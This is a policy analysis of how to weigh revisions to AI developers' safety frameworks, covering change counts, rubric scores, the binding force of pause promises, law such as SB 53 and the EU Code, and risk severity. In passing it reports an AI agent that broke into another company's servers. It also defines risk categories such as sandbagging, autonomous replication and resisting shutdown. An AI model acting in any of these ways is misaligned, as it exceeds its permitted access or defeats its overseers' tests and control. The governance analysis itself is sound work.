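The count also depends on how Zhu codes changes that strengthen a commitment in one way and weaken it in another, such as extending a test to more models but running it less often. Zhu codes every such change as weakened and flags it as mixed. The 54 mixed changes make up nearly a quarter of the recorded weakenings. Setting them aside lowers the weakening share from 75% to 70%, or 177 of 252. Counting them all as gains would lower it to 58%. If additions count as gains and mixed changes count as neither gains nor weakenings, the share is about 42%.

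Without Zhu's rule, a developer could hide a serious loss by attaching a small improvement to the same sentence. But the rule treats the loss in a mixed change as always outweighing the improvement, and a reader who wants to know whether the framework got stronger on balance needs to find out whether that is true of each change.

Whoever counts the changes must also choose where one commitment ends and the next begins. A clause split into three entries counts three times. Zhu's list has one entry for Anthropic's old promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them, and another for its promise to pause the training of comparable models. A reader might see both as a single commitment to stop when security falls short. The same happens with gains, since a developer that describes a new report in ten sentences may be credited with ten improvements.

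Zhu tested how much this matters for a different result, the share of changes that developers fail to identify in their own accounts. Grouping the changes by section of the framework lowered that share from 64% to 49%. Zhu doesn't report the same test for the balance of gains and losses, so we can't tell from the published figures whether grouping would substantially change the 75%.

The count also depends on how old commitments are matched to new ones. In the first pass, Anthropic's old rule on assessing a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute was counted as removed. On re-examination, Zhu treated the new schedule for Risk Reports as the rule's counterpart and recorded the rule as weakened. If the schedule had counted as a separate commitment, the same rewrite would have been recorded as one removal and one addition.

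The last of these choices is how to count relocation, which Zhu treats as a loss. That seems right when a promise becomes a recommendation to the industry, but less clearly right when it moves to another policy the developer publishes. Anthropic's old policy described plans for independent security audits. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document, now states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is shorter and vaguer, but Anthropic hasn't abandoned the practice. In this case the choice makes little difference to the total because relocations are so rare. Without them, the weakening share is 222 of 298, or 74%.

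Readers who agree on the list of changes can still disagree about how to total them. Zhu also traced Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, separately from the twelve pairs, and found four weakenings and one addition. Weakenings therefore made up 80% of its changes, compared with 65% for version 3.0. Judged by share, the minor update was the worse of the two revisions, which is absurd. Weakenings outnumbered other changes by 26 in version 3.0 and by three in version 3.1. This margin ranks the two revisions more sensibly, but it also makes verdicts on longer documents look more emphatic.

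### Meta's revision of April 2026

Meta's revision is the hardest case for the one-vote rule. Of the 49 commitments in the old framework, 25 stayed the same, 13 became stronger and 11 became weaker. Meta also added 57 commitments, more than the old framework contained. Counting additions as gains, gains outnumber losses 70 to 11, the widest margin of the twelve revisions.

The 11 losses include the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. The rule for the "critical" level above them changed similarly, from "Stop development" in Meta (2025) to "Develop with Mitigations" in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

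The size of this loss is debatable because the old text was ambiguous. It ruled out releasing a high-risk model externally, but it also required Meta to reduce such a model's risk to moderate levels, at which point the model could be released. Perhaps Meta always meant that a model with working safeguards could be released. Even "Stop development" applied only until Meta had identified adequate mitigations. On that reading, the company has only written down what it would have done anyway. A stricter reader could answer that "do not release" was a default that someone inside the company would have had to argue against, and that no such default remains.

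The new text is stricter in some places. Under the old critical threshold, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning one that would not occur without it. The main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should face some restriction. For chemical and biological risks, Meta also requires "strong additional evidence" that safeguards can withstand attack before it deploys a high-risk model. This requirement may be why Zhu flags the change at the high level as mixed.

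How much the new restriction protects anyone depends on what counts as sufficient. Meta gives the example of a test of whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use, and at least 40% of the time against typical attempts to get around its safeguards. Meta says it may raise these thresholds for more capable models. A reader who took "do not release" literally will probably find the 40% threshold a poor substitute.

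The additions vary just as much in importance. Some are substantial. The old framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while the new one adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Meta also promises a preparedness report with each major release, containing its test results and its reasons for deploying the model. Other additions are details of these promises. The passage introducing the reports has about ten sentences in which Meta says it will do something, such as explain why it has redacted information, and each could count as a separate commitment under Zhu's definition.

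Meta's new framework may well be stronger than the old one, because it covers a danger that the old one left out and requires the company to show much more of its evidence. But the score of 70 to 11 is a bad reason to think so. If Meta had deleted the restriction on releasing high-risk models instead of weakening it, the score would have been the same, because a removal and a weakening each count once against the new framework.

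### Scoring both versions and subtracting

The reader can also score the old and new frameworks against the same criteria and subtract one total from the other, which avoids listing changes at all. Stelling and colleagues designed their rubric partly for this kind of comparison. They grade each of the 65 criteria at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, then combine the grades, weighted by importance. If a criterion carrying 2% of the total falls from 75% to 25%, the framework loses one point overall (0.02 × 50).

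xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were at work, which allowed a direct comparison. In February 2025, xAI had committed to letting external red teams (testers who try to defeat a system's safeguards) test its models' safeguards. By August it promised only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification accordingly. In the one-vote count, this loss disappears into a tie of 17 to 17, where any single gain can cancel it. DeepMind's revision, which loses by only 17 to 15 in that count, included a move from "will" to "may" on updating its safety cases, the arguments it makes that a model's risk is acceptable. The rubric penalizes such wording, because discretionary language scores lower than a firm commitment. The revised frameworks scored 16% for xAI and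 20% for DeepMind.

A rubric score is harder to inflate than a count of changes. The number of criteria is fixed in advance, so a developer gains little by splitting one promise into ten sentences. Adding easy promises also has a limited effect, because once a framework scores 90% on a criterion, further promises there can raise that criterion's score by at most ten percentage points.

But the rubric covers only its own criteria. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes a process and cannot tell whether the process is any good. A developer can score well for defining a capability threshold even if a model could become dangerous before reaching it. Raising a threshold may therefore leave the score unchanged, although it could be the most important change in a revision. Zhu considered using a rubric but rejected it, partly because it would miss changes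 to commitments outside its criteria.

The weights can also create odd trade-offs. Stelling and colleagues weight four areas equally, including governance. Meta's 2025 framework scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, so naming a Director of Alignment and Risk would probably earn it points, which could offset some of what it lost by dropping "Do not release". That trade may or may not be fair, but whoever set the weights decided how much each change would count before reading the revision.

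Small differences between two scores are also unreliable. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and the difference between two scores carries the uncertainty of both. Microsoft received 90% for describing its governance, partly because of its six-monthly reviews. It has since made those reviews yearly, and scorers might disagree over whether to lower the grade to 75% or leave it at 90%. Scores from different editions of the rubric are even harder to compare, because the 2024 edition also covered documents other than frameworks.

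Neither a vote count nor a rubric captures the circumstances of a change. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, and Stelling and colleagues note that its performance on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. In August xAI published a final framework without them. A vote count records some weakened or removed commitments, and a rubric records lower scores. The results would have been the same if xAI had dropped the thresholds when no model was close to them.

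### Counting from the developer's own account

Most people read the changelog or the announcement rather than comparing two versions of a framework line by line. Anyone who counts gains and losses from those sources is working from a biased sample.

Zhu checked whether the developer's account identified each change fully, partly or not at all. An account partly identified a change if it named the commitment, or the group the commitment belongs to, without saying how it changed. In the eight revisions with an account, developers failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) and 62% of additions.

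This bias makes revisions look better than they are. In those eight revisions, 78% of all changes to existing commitments were weakenings, compared with 69% of the changes that developers fully identified. When additions are also counted, the shares are 48% and 41%. Even a long account can be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long but identifies only 28 of that version's 86 changes.

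The gap nearly disappears if partly identified changes count as disclosed. By that more lenient standard, developers left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu concludes that the asymmetry is in the partial announcements. For example, DeepMind described the threshold definitions in version 3.0 as "sharpened" when announcing it, although that version had removed the number from the definition for automated research.

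The right standard depends on how the reader uses the account. If she uses it to find passages to compare for herself, a partial mention is enough, and the lenient figures apply. If she counts changes directly from the account, a partial mention is useless or misleading, because she can't tell how to count the change and would probably have put "sharpened" under gains.

The stricter result also depends heavily on DeepMind, which fully identified none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions but 11 of the 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were not fully identified. That six-percentage-point gap is in the same direction, but with so few changes it is weak evidence of a general habit. Zhu does not infer an intention to conceal, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be advocates of whatever is new.

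For readers who see only the announcement, the bias may be worse than these figures suggest. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced the new framework, calls it "more rigorous" and claims it "strengthens how we make deployment decisions". The post doesn't mention that the new framework drops "Do not release". Zhu still counts the change as fully identified, because the changelog on the framework's last page states it plainly.

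## Weighting by how binding a commitment is

Meta's old "Do not release" rule counts as one lost commitment in a tally, whether Meta would have obeyed it or found a way around it. To weigh the loss, a reader has to estimate what the rule would have changed. New commitments need the same estimate, because a developer can easily promise to do something it already does.

Binding force expresses this as a difference between two chances:

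*binding force = chance that the safeguard is in place at the trigger with the clause − chance that it is in place at the trigger without the clause*

Suppose a policy commits a developer to pause training if a model reaches a threshold before its weights are secure. A reader thinks that, if this happened, the developer would pause with a probability of 0.25. Without the clause it might still pause, after a scare or under pressure from staff, and she puts that chance at 0.05. The clause then has a binding force of 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. In a hundred such situations it would produce twenty pauses that would not otherwise have happened. (Both figures assume that the trigger has come. The chance that it comes at all belongs to the timing weight.)

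How often a developer keeps a promise can be a misleading measure of how binding the promise is. If a developer follows a rule on vetting customers 95% of the time, but fear of lawsuits would have led it to vet them 90% of the time anyway, the rule has a force of only 0.05. A pause clause that it would follow only 25% of the time has four times that force if it would have paused 5% of the time without the clause.

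The clause is either in the policy when the trigger occurs or it isn't, so nobody can observe both the chance with the clause and the chance without it. The numbers are judgements, and their main use is to make readers say which of the two they are arguing about.

### Strict wording, precision and legal force

Scholars of international law face a similar problem with treaties, which range from vague declarations to detailed rules that a court can apply. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott et al., 2000) rates agreements on three scales. Obligation is how firmly a rule binds the parties, from an express denial of any legal intent to an unconditional duty. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret and apply it. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. US-Soviet arms control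 treaties, for example, were binding and precise, but no court could apply them.

Commitments in safety frameworks vary in the same way.

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause promise (version 2.2) | High, with an escape clause | Medium | Low: two executives decide |
| Anthropic's Roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks | Low: "not hard commitments" | High: a benchmark and a date | Low: Anthropic grades itself |
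| xAI's statement on outside red teams (August 2025) | Very low: "may" | Low | None |
| A framework that California law requires a developer to follow | High | Depends on the developer's drafting | High: the attorney general and courts |

All three scales describe the form of a commitment, but its binding force depends on its effect, which can be small even when the wording is strict. Anthropic listed model cards, a usage policy and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities among the firm commitments in its first policy. It acknowledged that these overlapped substantially with promises it had made to the White House two months earlier, so the strict wording probably changed little.

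The Roadmap goal is the reverse case. Anthropic finished its system for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) ahead of schedule, so a goal with almost no formal obligation can still be met. But finishing early doesn't show how likely Anthropic was to build the system without the goal. Anthropic had also explained that it might need such a system to stay ahead of attackers working for states, so it may well have built one even if it had announced nothing.

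A precise commitment can be more binding because a breach is easier to see. Anthropic's first policy required testing early enough to leave a sixfold "safety buffer" in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the number in version 2.0, on the grounds that the science of testing was too immature to determine the right buffer. A company that leaves a fourfold buffer when its policy requires sixfold is clearly in breach, but one that has promised to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold can nearly always argue that it has. If the sixfold figure was arbitrary, though, staff could have met it and still have been too close to the threshold.

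### What makes a commitment bind

The verb is the easiest thing to check. "Must" and "will" express duties, while "intend" and "aim" express plans, which a company can fail to carry out without breaking its word. "May" gives permission, and "recommend" is usually about what someone else should do.

xAI went most of the way down this scale in six months, when it replaced its statement that outside red teams would test its safeguards with one that it "may" show them unredacted publications. The change also replaced testing with reading, but the verb alone would have removed nearly all the force. xAI can do nothing at all and still comply with a "may", so critics have no breach to point to. The chance that outside testing happens is therefore about the same with the sentence as without it. How much was lost depends on what "would" had been worth, in a document that xAI had labelled a draft.

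A commitment that says "must" but has a wide exception can bind a developer less than one that says "intend" and has no exception. Suppose a developer would pause 50% of the time under a pause clause with no exception, and 5% of the time with no clause. The clause raises the chance of a pause by 45 percentage points. Now add an exception that applies in half of all cases and that the developer always uses. The chance of a pause falls to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%, so the clause raises it by only 22.5 points. An exception for rivals' conduct may weaken the clause more, because leading developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other, and the exception is then most likely to apply when the clause does.

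How binding a commitment is also depends on who decides whether it has been triggered. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, either executive could settle its meaning. Changing the policy required the board's approval, so the two executives could more easily find that a rule did not apply than repeal it. Much of the clause's force therefore depended on these two people. That need not make it ineffective, since a cautious chief executive might pause early.

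Outside checks help some commitments much more than others. Since version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find that Anthropic had failed to write a required report, but would not be asked whether the report reached the right conclusion. The review therefore strengthens promises to write, share and consult, but does little for a promise to pause, because that promise depends on a conclusion the reviewer is not asked to check.

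Concern for its reputation can help hold a company to commitments that reviewers do not enforce. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, so employees could expose a breach that might otherwise stay hidden. Keeping a promise may even benefit the company financially. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped when it delayed a model in November, at a time when the AI safety community was increasingly critical of the company. If investors reward caution, a pause costs less than people have assumed. But one movement in a share price is weak evidence, and a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt to training.

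### Anthropic's pause promise, version by version

| Version | Promise | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | "commit to pause the scaling" when safety procedures fall behind | An "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | "will pause training until" the security standard is in place | A rival nears or crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
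| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No general promise remains |

Version 1.0 had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help defend against it. Even then, Anthropic could do so only in consultation with governments and after making its case in public as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out using the dangers already posed by other companies' language models as an excuse when judging how much danger a model added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

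Version 1.0 also committed Anthropic to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and to keep customers supplied with existing models during one. These provisions may have made the clause more binding than the word "commit" did, since a company is more likely to pause if it can survive doing so.

Version 2.0 kept the commitment's firm wording but broadened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, which is close to the argument rejected in the version 1.0 footnote. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but it no longer had to consult governments first. It also replaced the promise about finances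 with an undertaking to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

The changelog lists eleven changes in version 2.0, but not the wider exit. It describes the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who relied on that summary would have concluded that the promise was as binding as before.

In version 2.2, Anthropic kept the pause promise and its exit the same but relaxed the standard for ending a pause. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That argument about risk is reasonable, but the change still made a pause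 less likely.

Version 3.0 then removed the general promise. Anthropic explained that it "cannot commit" to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry. Its later statement that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases is more binding than "may" but less binding than "intend".

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a pause at 0.40 under version 1.0, 0.25 under versions 2.0 and 2.2, and 0.05 with no promise. The promise then raised the chance of a pause by 0.35 at first, by 0.20 from October 2024, and by nothing from February 2026. On these invented but not unreasonable numbers, over two-fifths of the decline in that effect came in October 2024, sixteen months before the revision that made headlines.

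### Does dropping a doubtful promise cost little?

GovAI's Williams and Freund gave less weight to the loss of the pause promise, partly because they doubted Anthropic would ever pause and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Their reasoning can be laid out in three premises.

1. A promise protects people only by changing what the developer does when the trigger comes.
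2. Even with the promise, Anthropic was unlikely to pause.
3. The promise cannot have raised the chance of a pause by more than the whole chance of a pause with the promise in force.

Conclusion: dropping the promise loses little protection.

Premise 3 is simple arithmetic. If the chance of a pause with the promise was 0.10, its binding force was at most 0.10.

Premise 2 is a forecast, and Anthropic's recent conduct is evidence about it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. No general pause promise was in force. Evidence that a developer is cautious does not show that its promises have no effect. A reader might raise the chance of a pause without a promise from 0.05 to 0.15, and that change alone would make the old promise seem less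 important. But a company that will hold back a model without having promised to would presumably be readier to do so if it had promised. If the chance with the promise also rises, from 0.25 to 0.40, the binding force increases from 0.20 to 0.25.

Premise 1 is the weakest of the three, because a pause promise can work long before anyone has to pause. A company that expects to halt unless its security is ready has a reason to get its security ready. Suppose security would be ready in time in 50% of cases without the promise and 60% with it, and that the chance of a pause in the remaining cases is 0.05 without the promise and 0.25 with it. The chance that people are protected one way or the other is then:

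- with the promise: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70
- without it: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.525

The difference is 0.175. It would have been 0.10 if the promise had affected only the pause and left readiness at 50%. Someone who asks only whether Anthropic would really have paused misses the other 0.075, which comes from the promise's effect on readiness.

A commitment can also make behavior worse. If Karnofsky is right that the threat of a pause mainly discouraged staff from finding that a model had crossed a threshold, the promise to pause encouraged pausing but made assessments less candid. That is a better argument for dropping the promise than the claim that nobody would have kept it.

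The conclusion also depends on how severe a harm the clause guards against. A loss of 0.20 is small if that harm is a nuisance and very large if it is a catastrophe.

#### The cost of breaking a promise

Williams and Freund themselves raise the objection that the promise increased the reputational stakes, since deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators.

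Part of this objection is double counting. Fear of scrutiny is one reason the chance of a pause with the promise was 0.25 rather than 0.05, so it is already in the estimate. The estimate leaves out what happens in the other 75% of cases, when Anthropic breaks the promise. If one breach in ten led a government to impose the safeguard, that would add 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 to the protection the promise provided. Without a promise, there would be no breach to react to. Karnofsky doubts that the public would be alarmed, because the evidence of danger would probably be ambiguous by then. In that case the extra protection would be close to zero, but the objection would still hold in principle.

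#### People who relied on it

Many people treated the pause promise as binding, and GovAI's analysis accepts that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. Some of them relied on the promise when they chose where to work or defended the company in public.

A defender of the revision would be partly right to reply that this complaint is about fairness, not about how much protection was lost. A broken promise can wrong someone even if keeping it would never have protected anyone. But the episode also affects the value of Anthropic's other commitments because, as GovAI researchers note, people may now doubt that the company will keep its new ones.

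A reader who discounts the old pause promise because Anthropic would have broken it under pressure should also ask whether Anthropic would keep its new promises under that pressure. It is fairly likely to keep them, because publishing a report is much easier than stopping training. If Anthropic would publish Risk Reports 95% of the time with the requirement and 40% of the time without it (it had already published a sabotage report voluntarily), the requirement has a force of 0.55. That is higher than any plausible figure for the pause promise, though the requirement secures only a report rather than a pause in training.

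#### Rewarding weak promises

The most serious objection to discounting weak promises is that it rewards developers for making them weak. A company could announce a bold commitment, receive praise for it, widen its exceptions, and then delete it on the grounds that nobody believed in it anymore.

One reply is to judge every revision when it happens. On the numbers above, the promise lost 0.15 in October 2024 and 0.20 in February 2026, so assessing each step would capture the full loss of 0.35. But assessors can easily miss a step, as the changelog for version 2.0 shows. A promise can also weaken without any revision, for example if the company stops setting aside money for a pause.

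A better safeguard is to report how binding the commitment was both when the developer first made it and just before the revision. The first figure is the right one for judging whether the developer has kept faith with the people it asked to trust it, and the second is right for estimating how much danger the revision adds. The developer shouldn't get to use the lower figure for both purposes.

So the argument for treating the loss as minor works only for someone who thinks that the chance of a pause had already fallen to perhaps 0.10 or less and that the promise did nothing to speed up work on safeguards. Williams and Freund may hold both views about the higher thresholds. Readers who don't hold both should count the end of the promise as a substantial loss.

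### What the law adds

Law can make a clause in a framework more or less binding. A law that makes developers follow whatever they have written raises the chance that a safeguard is in place when the framework includes it, so the clause binds more. A law that requires the safeguard directly raises that chance with or without the clause. The safeguard is then more secure, but the clause adds less protection, so deleting it does less harm.

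California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly has the first effect. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

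The law does not say how good a justification must be, and it leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. A company can therefore lawfully drop a commitment before keeping it becomes expensive. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. The law's main contribution may be to make a breach a public violation of law, which employees and customers are likely to take more seriously than a broken promise.

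The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must implement their frameworks, assess at least yearly whether the frameworks are adequate and have been followed, and keep a changelog explaining how and why each version changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, unredacted access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

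Signatories to the Code agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Although Anthropic removed a similar general promise from its own policy in February, it still had this obligation under the Code. However, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the obligation has the same weakness as a clause that two executives interpret.

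Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The fines are for breaching the Act, and departing from the Code is not automatically a breach.

### Why developers keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a document for meeting legal requirements, separate from their main safety framework. Anthropic says it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, to stay focused on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk rather than expand to cover every legal duty. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, while SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

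There may be another reason, which neither company gives. A developer that faces a penalty for missing a target has an incentive to set easier targets. Keeping ambitious goals in a voluntary document lets it publish them without risking a penalty, but gives the public less assurance that it will meet them.

How much a commitment binds therefore depends partly on which document contains it. Suppose a developer would do what a clause requires 25% of the time if the clause were in a voluntary policy, 50% of the time if it were in a compliance document that the law requires the developer to follow, and 5% of the time if it were in neither. Measured against that 5% baseline, moving the clause from the voluntary policy to the compliance document raises its force from 0.20 to 0.45, and moving it the other way lowers its force by the same amount. Zhu's rule of counting every relocation as a loss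 can be too harsh. Anthropic's provisions on security audits, for example, gained a regulator who could enforce them when they moved to its compliance framework. Whether their force rose or fell depends on whether the new, vaguer wording is still specific enough for anyone to prove a breach.

The separation is incomplete because SB 53's ban on misleading statements is not limited to one document. A company could violate the law by claiming to follow its voluntary policy when it isn't, though failing to follow the policy might not itself be a violation.

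California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test how far liability for safety promises extends. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 over the July incident in which OpenAI's AI broke into another company's servers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its promises about safety and security are deceptive. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) emphasizes the claim that missing safeguards led to the attack. It is not clear that the case relies on any commitment in the Preparedness Framework. Neither allegation needs one, because a nuisance claim concerns the danger itself and a deception claim can rest on any public promise.

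Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more than SB 53's penalties. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. If the deception claim succeeds, developers will have a stronger reason to keep the promises in their voluntary policies, but also to write "may" where they used to write "will".

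## Weighting by the severity of the risk

Two commitments can be equally binding but protect against harms of very different severity. Suppose one clause makes a developer 20 percentage points more likely to publish its test results on time, and another makes it 20 percentage points more likely to keep a filter on questions about weapons. The clauses are equally binding, so a reader also needs to weight each by the severity of the harm it protects against.

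The weight given to a change should reflect how much harm that change adds or averts. People often weight the whole domain instead. For example, a reader who decides that biological weapons matter ten times as much as cyberattacks might count every change listed under biological weapons as ten, even though some alter a safeguard only slightly and others a great deal.

Suppose a revision adds a second yearly review of a developer's biological weapons filter and also adds customer vetting for models that can carry out cyberattacks.

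| | Engineered pandemic | Cyberattack on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance under the old text | 1.000% | 20% |
| Chance under the new text | 0.999% | 10% |
| Expected deaths averted | 100 | 500 |

The domains with the most severe risks often deserve the most weight, but only when the revision changes those risks enough. The pandemic is 2,000 times as deadly as the cyberattack, yet the vetting deserves five times the weight of the extra review. If the revision had instead abolished the biological filter and doubled the chance of a pandemic to 2%, it would have added 100,000 expected deaths, and the vetting would have been trivial by comparison.

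Decision analysts use a method called swing weighting, which doesn't require anyone to estimate deaths. The reader first writes down a worse and a better setting for each change. She then imagines a framework with every item at its worse setting and asks which single item she would most want to move to its better one. That move, or swing, scores 100. She scores the others against it, so a swing that seems a quarter as valuable gets 25. She can check the scores by adding them up. If two swings score 60 and 40, she should value having both as much as having only the swing that scored 100.

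The assessor should assume throughout that the trigger has been met and that the developer does what the text requires. Otherwise, if she doubts a promise, she would mark it down twice, once here and once when she judges how binding it is.

### What OpenAI moved in April 2025

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework is a good test of severity weights because OpenAI moved whole domains in and out of it. OpenAI measures the tracked categories before each major release and prepares safeguards for them. For the new research categories, it promises to develop tests and study how harm might occur, but it sets no capability thresholds.

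| Item | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category |
| Autonomous replication, long-range autonomy | Tracked, within "model autonomy" | Research categories |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within "model autonomy" | Tracked separately |
| Sandbagging, undermining safeguards | No category of their own | Research categories |
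| Unknown unknowns | A category | None |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources without help.

Version 1 set a critical threshold for autonomous replication, which a model reached if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. Version 2 has no threshold for it and lists it only as one of five research categories. A reader who sees only version 2 will probably take all five for additions. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards arguably are, but autonomous replication was demoted. Some experts still praised the new emphasis on it and counted the change as an improvement.

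OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Only one of these five criteria, severity, directly concerns how bad the harm would be, so a domain can leave the tracked list without anyone having judged it mild. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list largely because much of the information it would need to study the risk fully is classified.

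OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion are less clear. It wrote that the category did not fit its criteria, without saying which one, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

### The rankings behind the verdicts

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change for Fortune under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. The headline implies that OpenAI made a judgement about severity, which it may not have done, but several of the experts quoted did object on grounds of severity. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that detects AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a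 fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states.

Radsch measures severity differently from OpenAI. OpenAI counts total deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, while she asks how badly the most exposed people could suffer. A harm can therefore rank low on OpenAI's measure and high on hers.

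An unnamed safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable. He argued that OpenAI could handle the risk through its terms of service, that persuasion is hard to test before release, and that it is vaguer than the other risks. Only the first argument affects the severity weight. If terms of service work almost as well as testing before release, the change adds little risk, however dangerous manipulation may be. The other two are reasons a test might not work, but a risk that is hard to test for can still be severe.

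Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the revision "clearly better" but still "totally inadequate", "especially for misalignment risks". He ranks misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) well above misuse. He considers biological, chemical and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes", at least while the company can withdraw a misused model, because people would probably notice small abuses before large ones. Dropping persuasion seems right to him. He most values OpenAI's new attention to the danger from misaligned models used inside the company, since version 1 had a single sentence on alignment. Even so, he found that only advanced cyber capabilities clearly trigger the new safeguards.

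Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reached the opposite verdict. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), he called the new version "on net like a step backwards". He accepted the change in how it treats nuclear weapons but strongly disliked the demotion of autonomy and replication, and was "definitely not okay" with the removal of persuasion.

| Reader | Ranks highest | View of persuasion | Verdict |
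|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni and Radsch | Manipulation, of the risks they discuss | Grave in itself | Critical of its removal |
| Stein-Perlman | Misalignment | Mostly minor | Better, but inadequate |
| Mowshowitz | Loss of control over very capable AI | Grave, as a route to losing control | A step backwards |

Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz rank the domains in nearly the same order, so the ranking can't explain why they disagree. They are assessing different dangers. Stein-Perlman is thinking mainly of models that change people's opinions, though he also worries somewhat about manipulation and deception. Mowshowitz is thinking of a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which was the critical threshold in version 1. Such a model could persuade people that it was harmless. He therefore rejects the idea that harm from persuasion can be repaired afterwards,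 because the people who would have to repair it might no longer want to.

They also differ over "unknown unknowns", the old category for dangers nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz thinks guarding against such dangers was the whole point of a preparedness framework. Stein-Perlman says the category never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it. The second objection is partly about whether the category constrained OpenAI in practice.

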